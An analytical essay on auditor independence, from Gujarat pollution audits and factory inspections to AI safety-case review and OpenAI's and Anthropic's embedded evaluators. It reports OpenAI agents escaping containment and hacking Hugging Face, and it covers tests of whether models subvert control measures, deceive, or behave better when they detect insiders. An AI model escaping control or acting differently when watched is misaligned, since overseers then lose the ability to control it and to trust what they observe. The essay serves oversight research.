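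Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can request an external review of the August report. It had not done so when thezvi (2026) discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* and urged the Trust to request a review next time.

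## Rotating and checking the auditors: pollution audits in Gujarat and factory inspections

Factory owners in the Indian state of Gujarat hired and paid their own pollution auditors, so they could avoid a bad report by hiring someone more obliging the next year. This was simpler than the veto Anthropic held over METR's review of its risk report. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed how auditors were hired and paid for about half the plants. Its results are probably the best evidence that a regulator can fix ceremonial audits.

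### Audits for less than the cost of the readings

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections had failed to enforce the pollution limits. An auditor visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and fills in a standard report. A plant that files no report can have its water and electricity cut off. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years and can decertify those that cheat. No audit firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

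Audit prices suggest that auditors were not doing the work these rules required. Taking and analysing all the readings at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800), but plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. Many auditors were presumably leaving out measurements and making up the results.

An auditor who invents a reading commits fraud, but the system around the auditors was ceremonial. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the results were unreliable, and the regulator's review of the reports was mostly a formality. Industry tried unsuccessfully to end the audits in court, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them.

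### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. For 240 plants the old system continued. The other 233, which the researchers chose at random, had new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
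3. Staff from independent engineering colleges came back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, where the auditors had no warning that this might happen. The researchers could then compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups:

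| | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the re-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| False passes (the difference) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new rules therefore cut false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more violations at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest firms.

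Under the old system, 73% of the smoke-particle readings that auditors reported were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with 19% of readings in the re-checks. A plant that appears to comply narrowly probably attracts less suspicion than one that reports very little pollution. Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' readings were still in this range, compared with 14% in the re-checks, so some misreporting continued.

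These figures allow a rough estimate of how well the audits separated readings within the limit from those above it. Under the old system, 44.3% of readings broke the limit, and auditors passed at least 65% of those (28.8 ÷ 44.3). Even if auditors passed every reading within the limit, such a reading was only about 1.5 times as likely to pass as one above it. Under the new rules, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 7. Both ratios are upper bounds, because if auditors failed some readings within the limit, they must have passed more of those above it than the calculation assumes.

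### Honest reports and cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the pollution itself. On average it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

One common measure of water pollution had a legal limit of 30 milligrams per litre and a standard deviation of about 200 at plants that discharged without further treatment. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations in that pollutant would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit itself. But a few extremely dirty plants under the old system influenced the average. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.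 They have reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine, including the plants' records of past violations.

The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the improvement and usually stayed over the limit. This is probably because plants cleaned up when an honest report could lead to a serious penalty. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases where it exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where it was at less than one and a half times the limit. A more accurate review of an AI model would likewise change little if no finding could delay its release.

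### Which change did the work?

The researchers introduced the new rules as a package because they had too few plants to test each part separately. The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much random assignment, the central fund, the re-checks and the bonuses each contributed.

When the bonuses began in the second year, reported pollution at the plants with assigned auditors rose by 0.26 standard deviations, interrupting a steady decline. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped, although the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed that month might explain the rise. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the old system became more accurate after a surprise re-check at one of their plants.

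Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others to work. An auditor who is paid more but never re-checked can keep the extra money without doing better audits. Re-checks alone deter little if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still attracts clients. And an auditor whom nobody can dismiss will still skip measurements if the fee does not cover them. The argument is persuasive, but the experiment did not test it.

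The Gujarat evidence gives little support to rotation on its own. The rules already set a three-year limit on audit firms, but false passes were still common. The regulator may not have enforced the limit, but even if it had, each plant could simply have chosen another auditor who wanted to please it.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. They followed it for only two years and warn that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

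### When the same auditor comes back

In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire killed hundreds of workers there, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) investigated what makes such auditors report more or fewer violations. They used records of 16,795 audits by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009, covering 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The auditors checked for problems such as child labour, excessive working hours and blocked fire exits, and reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

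Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory with one another, taking into account how many times auditors had already inspected it:

| Difference between audits | Effect on reported violations |
|---|---|
| Somebody on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand buying its goods | 8% fewer |
| The best-trained member had taken one more training course | 0.14 more per audit, or about 2% |
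| The team was all female instead of all male | About 5% more |
| The team was mixed instead of all male | 7% more |

More experienced auditors reported more violations, though each extra year added less. Postgraduate degrees made no clear difference. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors may look mainly at what they examined last time, or may have become friendly with the managers. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

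The factory inspection study had no re-checks, unlike the Gujarat study, so its data show how many violations auditors reported but not how many existed. A new auditor who reports more violations may be more alert, or may be listing trivial problems that an auditor who has visited before knows to be harmless. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, which makes a misleading comparison less likely, but it did not assign them at random.

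Short and colleagues recommend that brands require regular rotation of auditors. The average gain would be modest, about a quarter of a violation (4 per cent of 6.5), or roughly what the team would gain if its best-trained member took two more courses. Managers at several auditing firms also said that sending the same person back saves time and money. But the benefit could be larger at the few factories with something serious to hide, because familiarity may do a lot of harm there even if it does little at most factories.

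### How long should an auditor stay?

Accountants have argued for decades about whether companies should have to rotate their auditors. When the US Congress was considering the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, testified for mandatory rotation. Congress instead limited how long one partner could lead a company's audit. The European Union later required listed companies to change audit firms, normally after ten years.

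The main argument against rotation is that a new accountant needs time to learn a client's books and may miss things a predecessor would have noticed. Duflo and colleagues accept this, and suggest that auditors in complicated settings should stay longer than one year. A company's accounts take much longer to understand than a reading from a chimney, so neither the Gujarat experiment nor the factory study can settle whether accountants should rotate.

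How often a company changes its auditor can affect how many faults are found. Suppose that an auditor finds 50% of the faults in the first year with a client and 70% in the second, after learning how the business works, and that familiarity then lowers the figure by 5 percentage points every year. A company that changes its auditor every year will catch 50% of faults on average. Changing every three years will raise the average to about 62%, but changing every ten years will bring it back to 50%. The best interval would be longer if auditors learned more slowly or familiarity affected them less. California requires companies to change the firm that verifies their greenhouse gas emissions every six years, but the right interval for a safety case could be quite different.

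### Planting faults to test the reviewers

The re-checks in Gujarat worked because an engineer could go back and measure the same chimney, but no follow-up measurement can show whether an AI model will cause a catastrophe. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by Rahman (2012), in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. The equivalent for a document is to plant faults in it and see whether the reviewer reports them.

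Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Some reviewers received face-to-face training, some a self-study package and some no training. Before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. They found 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

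The reviewers most often noticed the error of assigning patients to treatments in a biased way. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper spotted this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. If three reviewers each found a random 30% of the errors, they would together find about 66%, but real reviewers will find fewer if they all notice the same conspicuous ones.

Training reviewers had only a slight effect. *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained ones 2.7. Cochrane has low confidence in this result, which comes from a single trial with 418 reviewers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, 418 is also the smallest number of reviewers who read any one of the three papers in the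 *BMJ* study. The Cochrane and *BMJ* results therefore probably come from the same trial, in which case counting them separately would count the same evidence twice.

Journal reviewers are usually unpaid and may spend only a few hours on a paper, so a team that spends months on a safety case should do better. Longer training might also achieve more than a short training package. In the factory study, a team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses reported about one more violation per audit than a team whose best-trained member had taken two.

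### What it means to find three faults out of ten

A company could test a safety review in the same way. Somebody outside the review team would insert ten faults into a copy of the infusion pump's safety case and give a sealed list of them to a third person. One fault might be a bench test run only with a fresh battery, and another might be a citation to a report that supports only a weaker claim. After the review, the company would open the list, count the faults the reviewers found and make sure that none had ended up in the real document.

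Suppose that the reviewers find three of the ten planted faults and six real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, then

estimated real faults = real faults found ÷ share of planted faults found = 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20.

About 14 real faults would remain in the safety case. This estimate is very rough, because reviewers who find three out of ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval), so the total could be as low as nine or as high as 90.

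If the reviewers had found no real faults, the formula would give a misleading estimate of zero. Reviewers with a 30% chance of finding each of three independent faults would miss all three about a third of the time. If any one of the planted faults would make the pump unsafe, a pump with one such fault would pass 70% of the time. A board that was 90% confident in the pump before the review should be only about 93% confident after a pass.

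The assumption that real and planted faults are equally easy to find is probably too optimistic. The authors of a safety case have already removed the faults they noticed, so the real faults that remain are the ones they missed. Reviewers with similar training are likely to miss many of the same ones. Suppose that authors and reviewers each miss 10% of all faults, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. The share that both miss is then

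0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

The reviewers would find 90% of randomly planted faults, but only 45% of the faults the authors had missed. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes the same problem for AI auditors that share an underlying model with the system they examine. A company could make its test more realistic by planting faults that earlier authors missed and others later found.

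Reviewers might also look only for the planted faults and stop once they thought they had found them all. The company could discourage this by not saying how many there are and by sometimes planting none.

### Rotating safety cases

Searches found no proposal, from AI laboratories or anyone else, to rotate AI safety cases among reviewers. In a related proposal, Barrett and colleagues suggest that a safety case be challenged first by the team that wrote it, then by experts elsewhere in the company, and finally by outsiders. The team would revise the case after each stage. Each group would bring a fresh view, but nothing would prevent the same people from challenging every later version until they were as used to it as the team that wrote it.

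*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, discusses cooling-off periods, during which former employees may not audit the company. If a long period would exclude too many experts, recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question, without leading the audit. The same compromise might work for reviewers at the end of their term, who could explain a difficult test to their successors without helping to decide the verdict.

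The shortage of experts would be a serious obstacle. Suppose 20 people can properly review one company's safety case. Eight work for the company or own its shares, four left it too recently, and three did the last review, so only five remain. Some of those five may work for competitors, and the company will not want to show them its secrets. Buhl and colleagues point out that more independent reviewers, such as an ethics board, may have less time and less practical experience with the models than the company's own safety team.

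New reviewers also need access to confidential evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends making it available, where possible, to trusted outsiders under controlled conditions. Each new reviewer would first have to earn that trust, and for a military system or a nuclear plant might also have to wait for a security clearance. A company in a hurry will therefore be tempted to go back to its previous reviewers.

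New reviewers would then have to understand the case, and Yu and colleagues note that case authors may assume reviewers know the system as well as they do. With frequent rotation, each new reviewer has to work out the argument again. But rotation can also reveal gaps that a regular reviewer fills in from memory. A newcomer who cannot find out why the company chose a particular test will have to ask, and may learn that nobody remembers.

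Replacing a third of the team at each review would keep some of the old knowledge while bringing in people without it. The newcomers could write down their doubts before talking to the rest of the team, as the DeepMind reviewers did. The company could then plant faults in the safety case, have the newcomers and the veterans look for them separately, and adjust how long reviewers serve according to which group finds more.

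## Independent challenge teams and outside evaluators at AI laboratories

Rotation changes who reviews a safety case, but new reviewers may still think their job is to help it through. A challenge team consists of people outside the group that wrote the case, whose task is to find what is wrong with it. How independent they are depends on the answers to four questions:

- Who appoints the team, and who can dismiss it?
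- What evidence can it see, and whom can it talk to?
- Can it stop or delay a decision?
- Who decides what it publishes?

A team can do well on one of these and badly on another. METR, for instance, saw Anthropic's unpublished questionnaire, but Anthropic could have vetoed its review.

### Challenge at British nuclear sites

Companies that run British nuclear sites put their most safety-significant proposals through an independent nuclear safety assessment. The assessors usually work for the same company, but outside the project and its chain of command. They read the safety case, question the engineers who wrote it and state in writing whether they accept it. The project team normally has to settle the assessors' objections before going ahead.

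Under the standard site licence, the company must also have a nuclear safety committee with at least one member who is independent of its operations. The company may reject the committee's advice, but must then notify the Office for Nuclear Regulation and give its reasons. The regulator also examines the proposals it considers most important, and can withhold permission for them.

The first challengers in this system are employees, who know the plant and can open confidential files without anyone having to negotiate a contract first. Outsiders are not always better. QinetiQ, for example, signed off BAE Systems' work on the Nimrod without reading it. But employees depend on the company for their pay and promotion, so the arrangement would be much weaker without a regulator behind it. As with most safety activities, there seems to be no controlled test of how many faults the assessors find.

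### Assigned critics and sincere ones

A company can also appoint a critic and ignore what the critic says. If a devil's advocate has to object to every safety case, an objection alone is no evidence of danger, because a safe system is just as likely to receive one. Only the content of the objection can help reveal a danger, and colleagues may not listen closely if they regard it as a performance.

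In 1990 the management scholar Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments on devil's advocates. He found that people made better decisions when they received an expert recommendation and a devil's advocate's critique of it than when they received the recommendation alone, so even a critic who is playing a part can be useful. The evidence was less clear for dialectical inquiry, in which people received two opposing plans.

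In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups in which they had asked someone to play devil's advocate. The groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better ideas, even when the devil's advocate privately agreed with the assigned position. In a related experiment, people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further reasons for the view they already held.

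These results are compatible, because Schwenk compared devil's advocates with no critic and Nemeth compared them with sincere critics. Both studies relied on short tasks, and engineers who spend months on a safety case may behave differently. Still, a board that wants a challenge team would do well to look first for people who already doubt the case. It could ask staff privately which claim they trust least, and invite those with the most serious doubts to join. A sincere critic can be wrong, and one who objects to every release for years will become as predictable as a devil's advocate.

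### Challenge inside AI companies

Barrett and colleagues propose a "dialectical method" for AI safety cases. The developer argues that a system is safe, and challengers have the explicit goal of finding flaws in the developer's reasoning. Some challengers would be "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the company.

Challengers may raise more doubts than a company has time to investigate, so Barrett and colleagues rank each doubt by four things:

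- how much it could lower confidence in the top claim
- whether it threatens the logic of the argument
- how likely it is to prove justified
- how much work it would take to resolve

Suppose one doubt about the infusion pump has a 30% chance of being right, would lower confidence by 20 percentage points and would take two days to investigate. Another has a 5% chance of being right, would lower confidence by 60 points and would take ten days. Investigating the first would lower confidence by an expected 3 points per day of work (0.3 × 20 ÷ 2), compared with 0.3 for the second (0.05 × 60 ÷ 10), so it makes sense to start with the first. But if the release date arrives before anyone reaches the second, the doubt with the worst consequences will not have been investigated.

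Barrett and colleagues also note that a developer can remove a doubt by changing either the system or the safety case. Narrowing a claim is sometimes the honest response, but it usually takes less work than a redesign, so challengers should check which one the developer chose.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team already does a similar job within the company. It wrote the internal review that Anthropic published alongside METR's in October 2025. Like the nuclear assessors, the team works for the company it checks. But unlike the assessors' employers, Anthropic does not seem to have to explain itself to a regulator whenever it rejects the team's advice.

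OpenAI turned to safety cases after its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment in July 2026 and hacked the software company Hugging Face. On 29 September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three* reports that OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It was still working on a framework. Many of the guidelines were more concrete. For example, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, set thresholds that block further progress, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do.

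OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases by 18 November. It now requires a safety review before employees can use a research model, and another before the model is released to the public. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. The word "may" matters because managers are likely to skip an optional challenge when they are in a hurry.

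A review at the end of the research stage also comes after the company has trained the model, and the Hugging Face attack showed that a model can do harm before anyone has approved it for ordinary use. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders went further and proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor what a model does. The leaders suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

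An agreed threshold would give a challenge team a definite standard to hold the company to. DeepMind had no explicit rule of this kind when it published its scheming safety case. OpenAI has only proposed one, and it wants its competitors to adopt common standards partly because pausing its own training in September was costly.

### From a pledge to a contract

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. To let others verify such a slowdown, he proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and the right to publish. The company could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a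 finding because it was unfavourable.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised on the same day that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" there too.

On 29 September executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to monitor their systems and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, rightly objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different rigour. Desai heads a firm that sells such assessments and would profit from stricter rules.

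Anthropic moved first, announcing in mid-September that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access. Accenture also has a business arrangement with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this potential conflict of interest. Accenture might keep the two kinds of work separate, but it has a commercial reason not to upset Anthropic. Gujarat's auditors had a similar incentive before the experiment there assigned them to plants at random.

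OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research and Transluce, like METR, test AI models, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Details of the terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes much of OpenAI's announcement.

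| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the measures meant to control them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company's monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the access agreed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
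| Goodfire | The inside of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to independent challenge. It will help OpenAI debug training runs, so it would be partly judging its own work if it later assessed the resulting models. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help.

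The four claims that Apollo will test resemble those in the middle of an argument graph: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it in internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. One clear example would refute the third claim, but finding none would be much weaker evidence for it. If one session in 100,000 contained an attempt and Apollo examined a random 10,000, it would have about a 90% chance of seeing none. OpenAI will also give Apollo behaviour that its monitors have flagged, which should improve the odds of finding an attempt unless the monitors miss it too.

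None of these assessments could have produced results by the end of November. Transluce's six-week assessment runs into January, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it with a more complete one in early 2027, but they have not yet agreed on the terms.

### How much the evaluators can see

Critics immediately objected that OpenAI had offered less than Altman promised. Transluce agrees, writing that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with their unedited written reasoning. It will also see selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documentation. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it.

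NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who complains that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

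In the case of the 737 MAX, people at Boeing knew about the ten-second MCAS test and the FAA did not. To find something like that, an evaluator needs to hear from people the company did not think to list. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none. He argued that auditors primarily need access to people.

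OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, wrote that the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A company has good reason to restrict outsiders, since a stolen model or a leaked security flaw could cause serious harm. That risk is a reason to check evaluators' backgrounds, as OpenAI will do for Transluce, but it does less to explain why an evaluator who has passed the check cannot talk to an engineer alone.

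METR had asked for more as well. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR had wanted evaluators ideally to have the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

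Outside evaluators can be as short of time as they are of access. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examine its internal records. They initially had two days on site and ended up with six. They had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before its release, but got four. Under the voluntary disclosure standard that SecureBio followed, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work, so a reader who sees only that it tested the model might overestimate how much it checked.

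Evaluators who work inside a company may also come to like it. Chiodo imagines them with a badge and a desk, enjoying staff drinks on Fridays and finding it harder to criticise people who have almost become friends. The factory study gives this worry some support, because teams with a returning auditor reported slightly fewer violations.

Models may behave differently with insiders. Krywko describes research by Transluce that varied who the user appeared to be while keeping the task the same. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI company. An embedded evaluator who uses an employee's account may therefore see slightly better behaviour than a customer would.

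### Payment and control over the report

OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing, equipment and workspace, but Transluce is not taking payment. METR generally takes no payment from AI companies either, but it has disclosed that working with unreleased models, and using products without paying for all the computing, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with the companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people who work at them. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be agreeable if it needs the company's permission to return next year.

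It would be hard to find evaluators without such ties. Robin Bloomfield told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, attributes the problem to bargaining power, since companies can almost dictate their terms. He wants a law that requires outside evaluation and specifies how extensive it must be. Such a law would help most with access and time, and less with friendships, which would remain even if evaluators disclosed them.

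The publication terms are better than those METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report in the spring. Apollo and Transluce will write their own reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Both can tell readers how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also publish a list of its requests for access and OpenAI's answers, so readers could treat a reassuring conclusion with more caution if OpenAI had refused something important.

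Two restrictions are more worrying. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its terms also do not let it delay a training run or a release, although the Safety and Security Committee will receive its complete findings and Transluce can take disputes to the committee.

The other restriction is that Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against gossip and honest misunderstandings. But if only those present know that something happened, OpenAI can keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo is then allowed to say that OpenAI declined, which is useful only if readers can tell roughly what it declined to confirm.

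### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The rules on talking to outsiders were already causing tension. In about early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company had parted with three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

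Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

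Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang said the stated reason for her dismissal was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had been given access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

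OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. It said an investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside group. In a statement carried in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders referred to "a significant breach of trust" that the three had not mentioned in their public letter. They did not say what it was, because they generally keep employment matters private.

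The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it cannot easily publish, and a company that holds dangerous technology must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets. But OpenAI has given outsiders no evidence they can check, and METR, which might know something about two of the cases, declined to comment.

The answer may make little difference to evaluators. An employee who does not know which conversation led to a colleague losing his job will probably say less to METR, and a challenge team most needs to hear from the more candid employees, like Nemeth's sincere dissenters. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in their letter.

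They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR. OpenAI did not withdraw, and METR was among the assessors it announced in November. The rules for Apollo are at least written down, so employees can now see what is allowed. They can also see that the company will know about any serious conversation with an evaluator, unless it has already approved them to speak.

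### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

The largest count of how AI companies respond to outside evaluators is in Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about leading AI models. They then narrowed these down:

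| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that may show a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Of those, findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those, findings with no specific and proportionate response on record | 154 (86%) |

They used the companies' own published safety frameworks to decide what might be a credible hazard, so a company could not easily dismiss the findings as irrelevant. A response counted if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings received such a response.

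This strict test does not show that companies ignored the other 154. A company might fix a flaw quietly because announcing it would help attackers or because its engineers had already found it. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, the true share would be 57% rather than 14%. The count could also be too high, since a company may credit an outsider with a change it had already planned.

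Companies may have fixed more than they announced, but outsiders cannot tell which findings were fixed, so an evaluation gives them less reassurance. Suppose a challenge team recognises 80% of unsafe systems, but the company acts on only one objection in seven, roughly the documented share. About 89% of unsafe systems would then go ahead, compared with 20% if the company acted on every objection. Even if the team recognised every unsafe system, about 86% would still go ahead.

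Governments responded slightly more often. Casper and his colleagues found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some documented influence on policy, but only one led to binding action. Outside work can also have effects that are harder to count. According to NPR, a recent METR report on how far AI has accelerated Anthropic's own research led some people to call for new regulation. When an accident and an outside report reveal the same weakness, it is hard to say which prompted the repair. For example, OpenAI dates its stricter safeguards from the Hugging Face attack, which its own agents carried out and METR and Redwood later investigated.

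The Belfer study comes close to applying Rae and Alexander's test of how often a safety activity leads to a significant change, but it cannot distinguish evaluations that found nothing new from those that found something the company chose not to act on. It also does not compare companies that faced outside evaluators with companies that did not.

Casper and his colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A response mechanism would be the easiest to introduce. For each serious finding, a company could publish within a fixed time what it had changed, or why it had changed nothing. Any details that would help attackers could go only to a regulator. British nuclear companies already have to do something similar when they reject their safety committee's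 advice.
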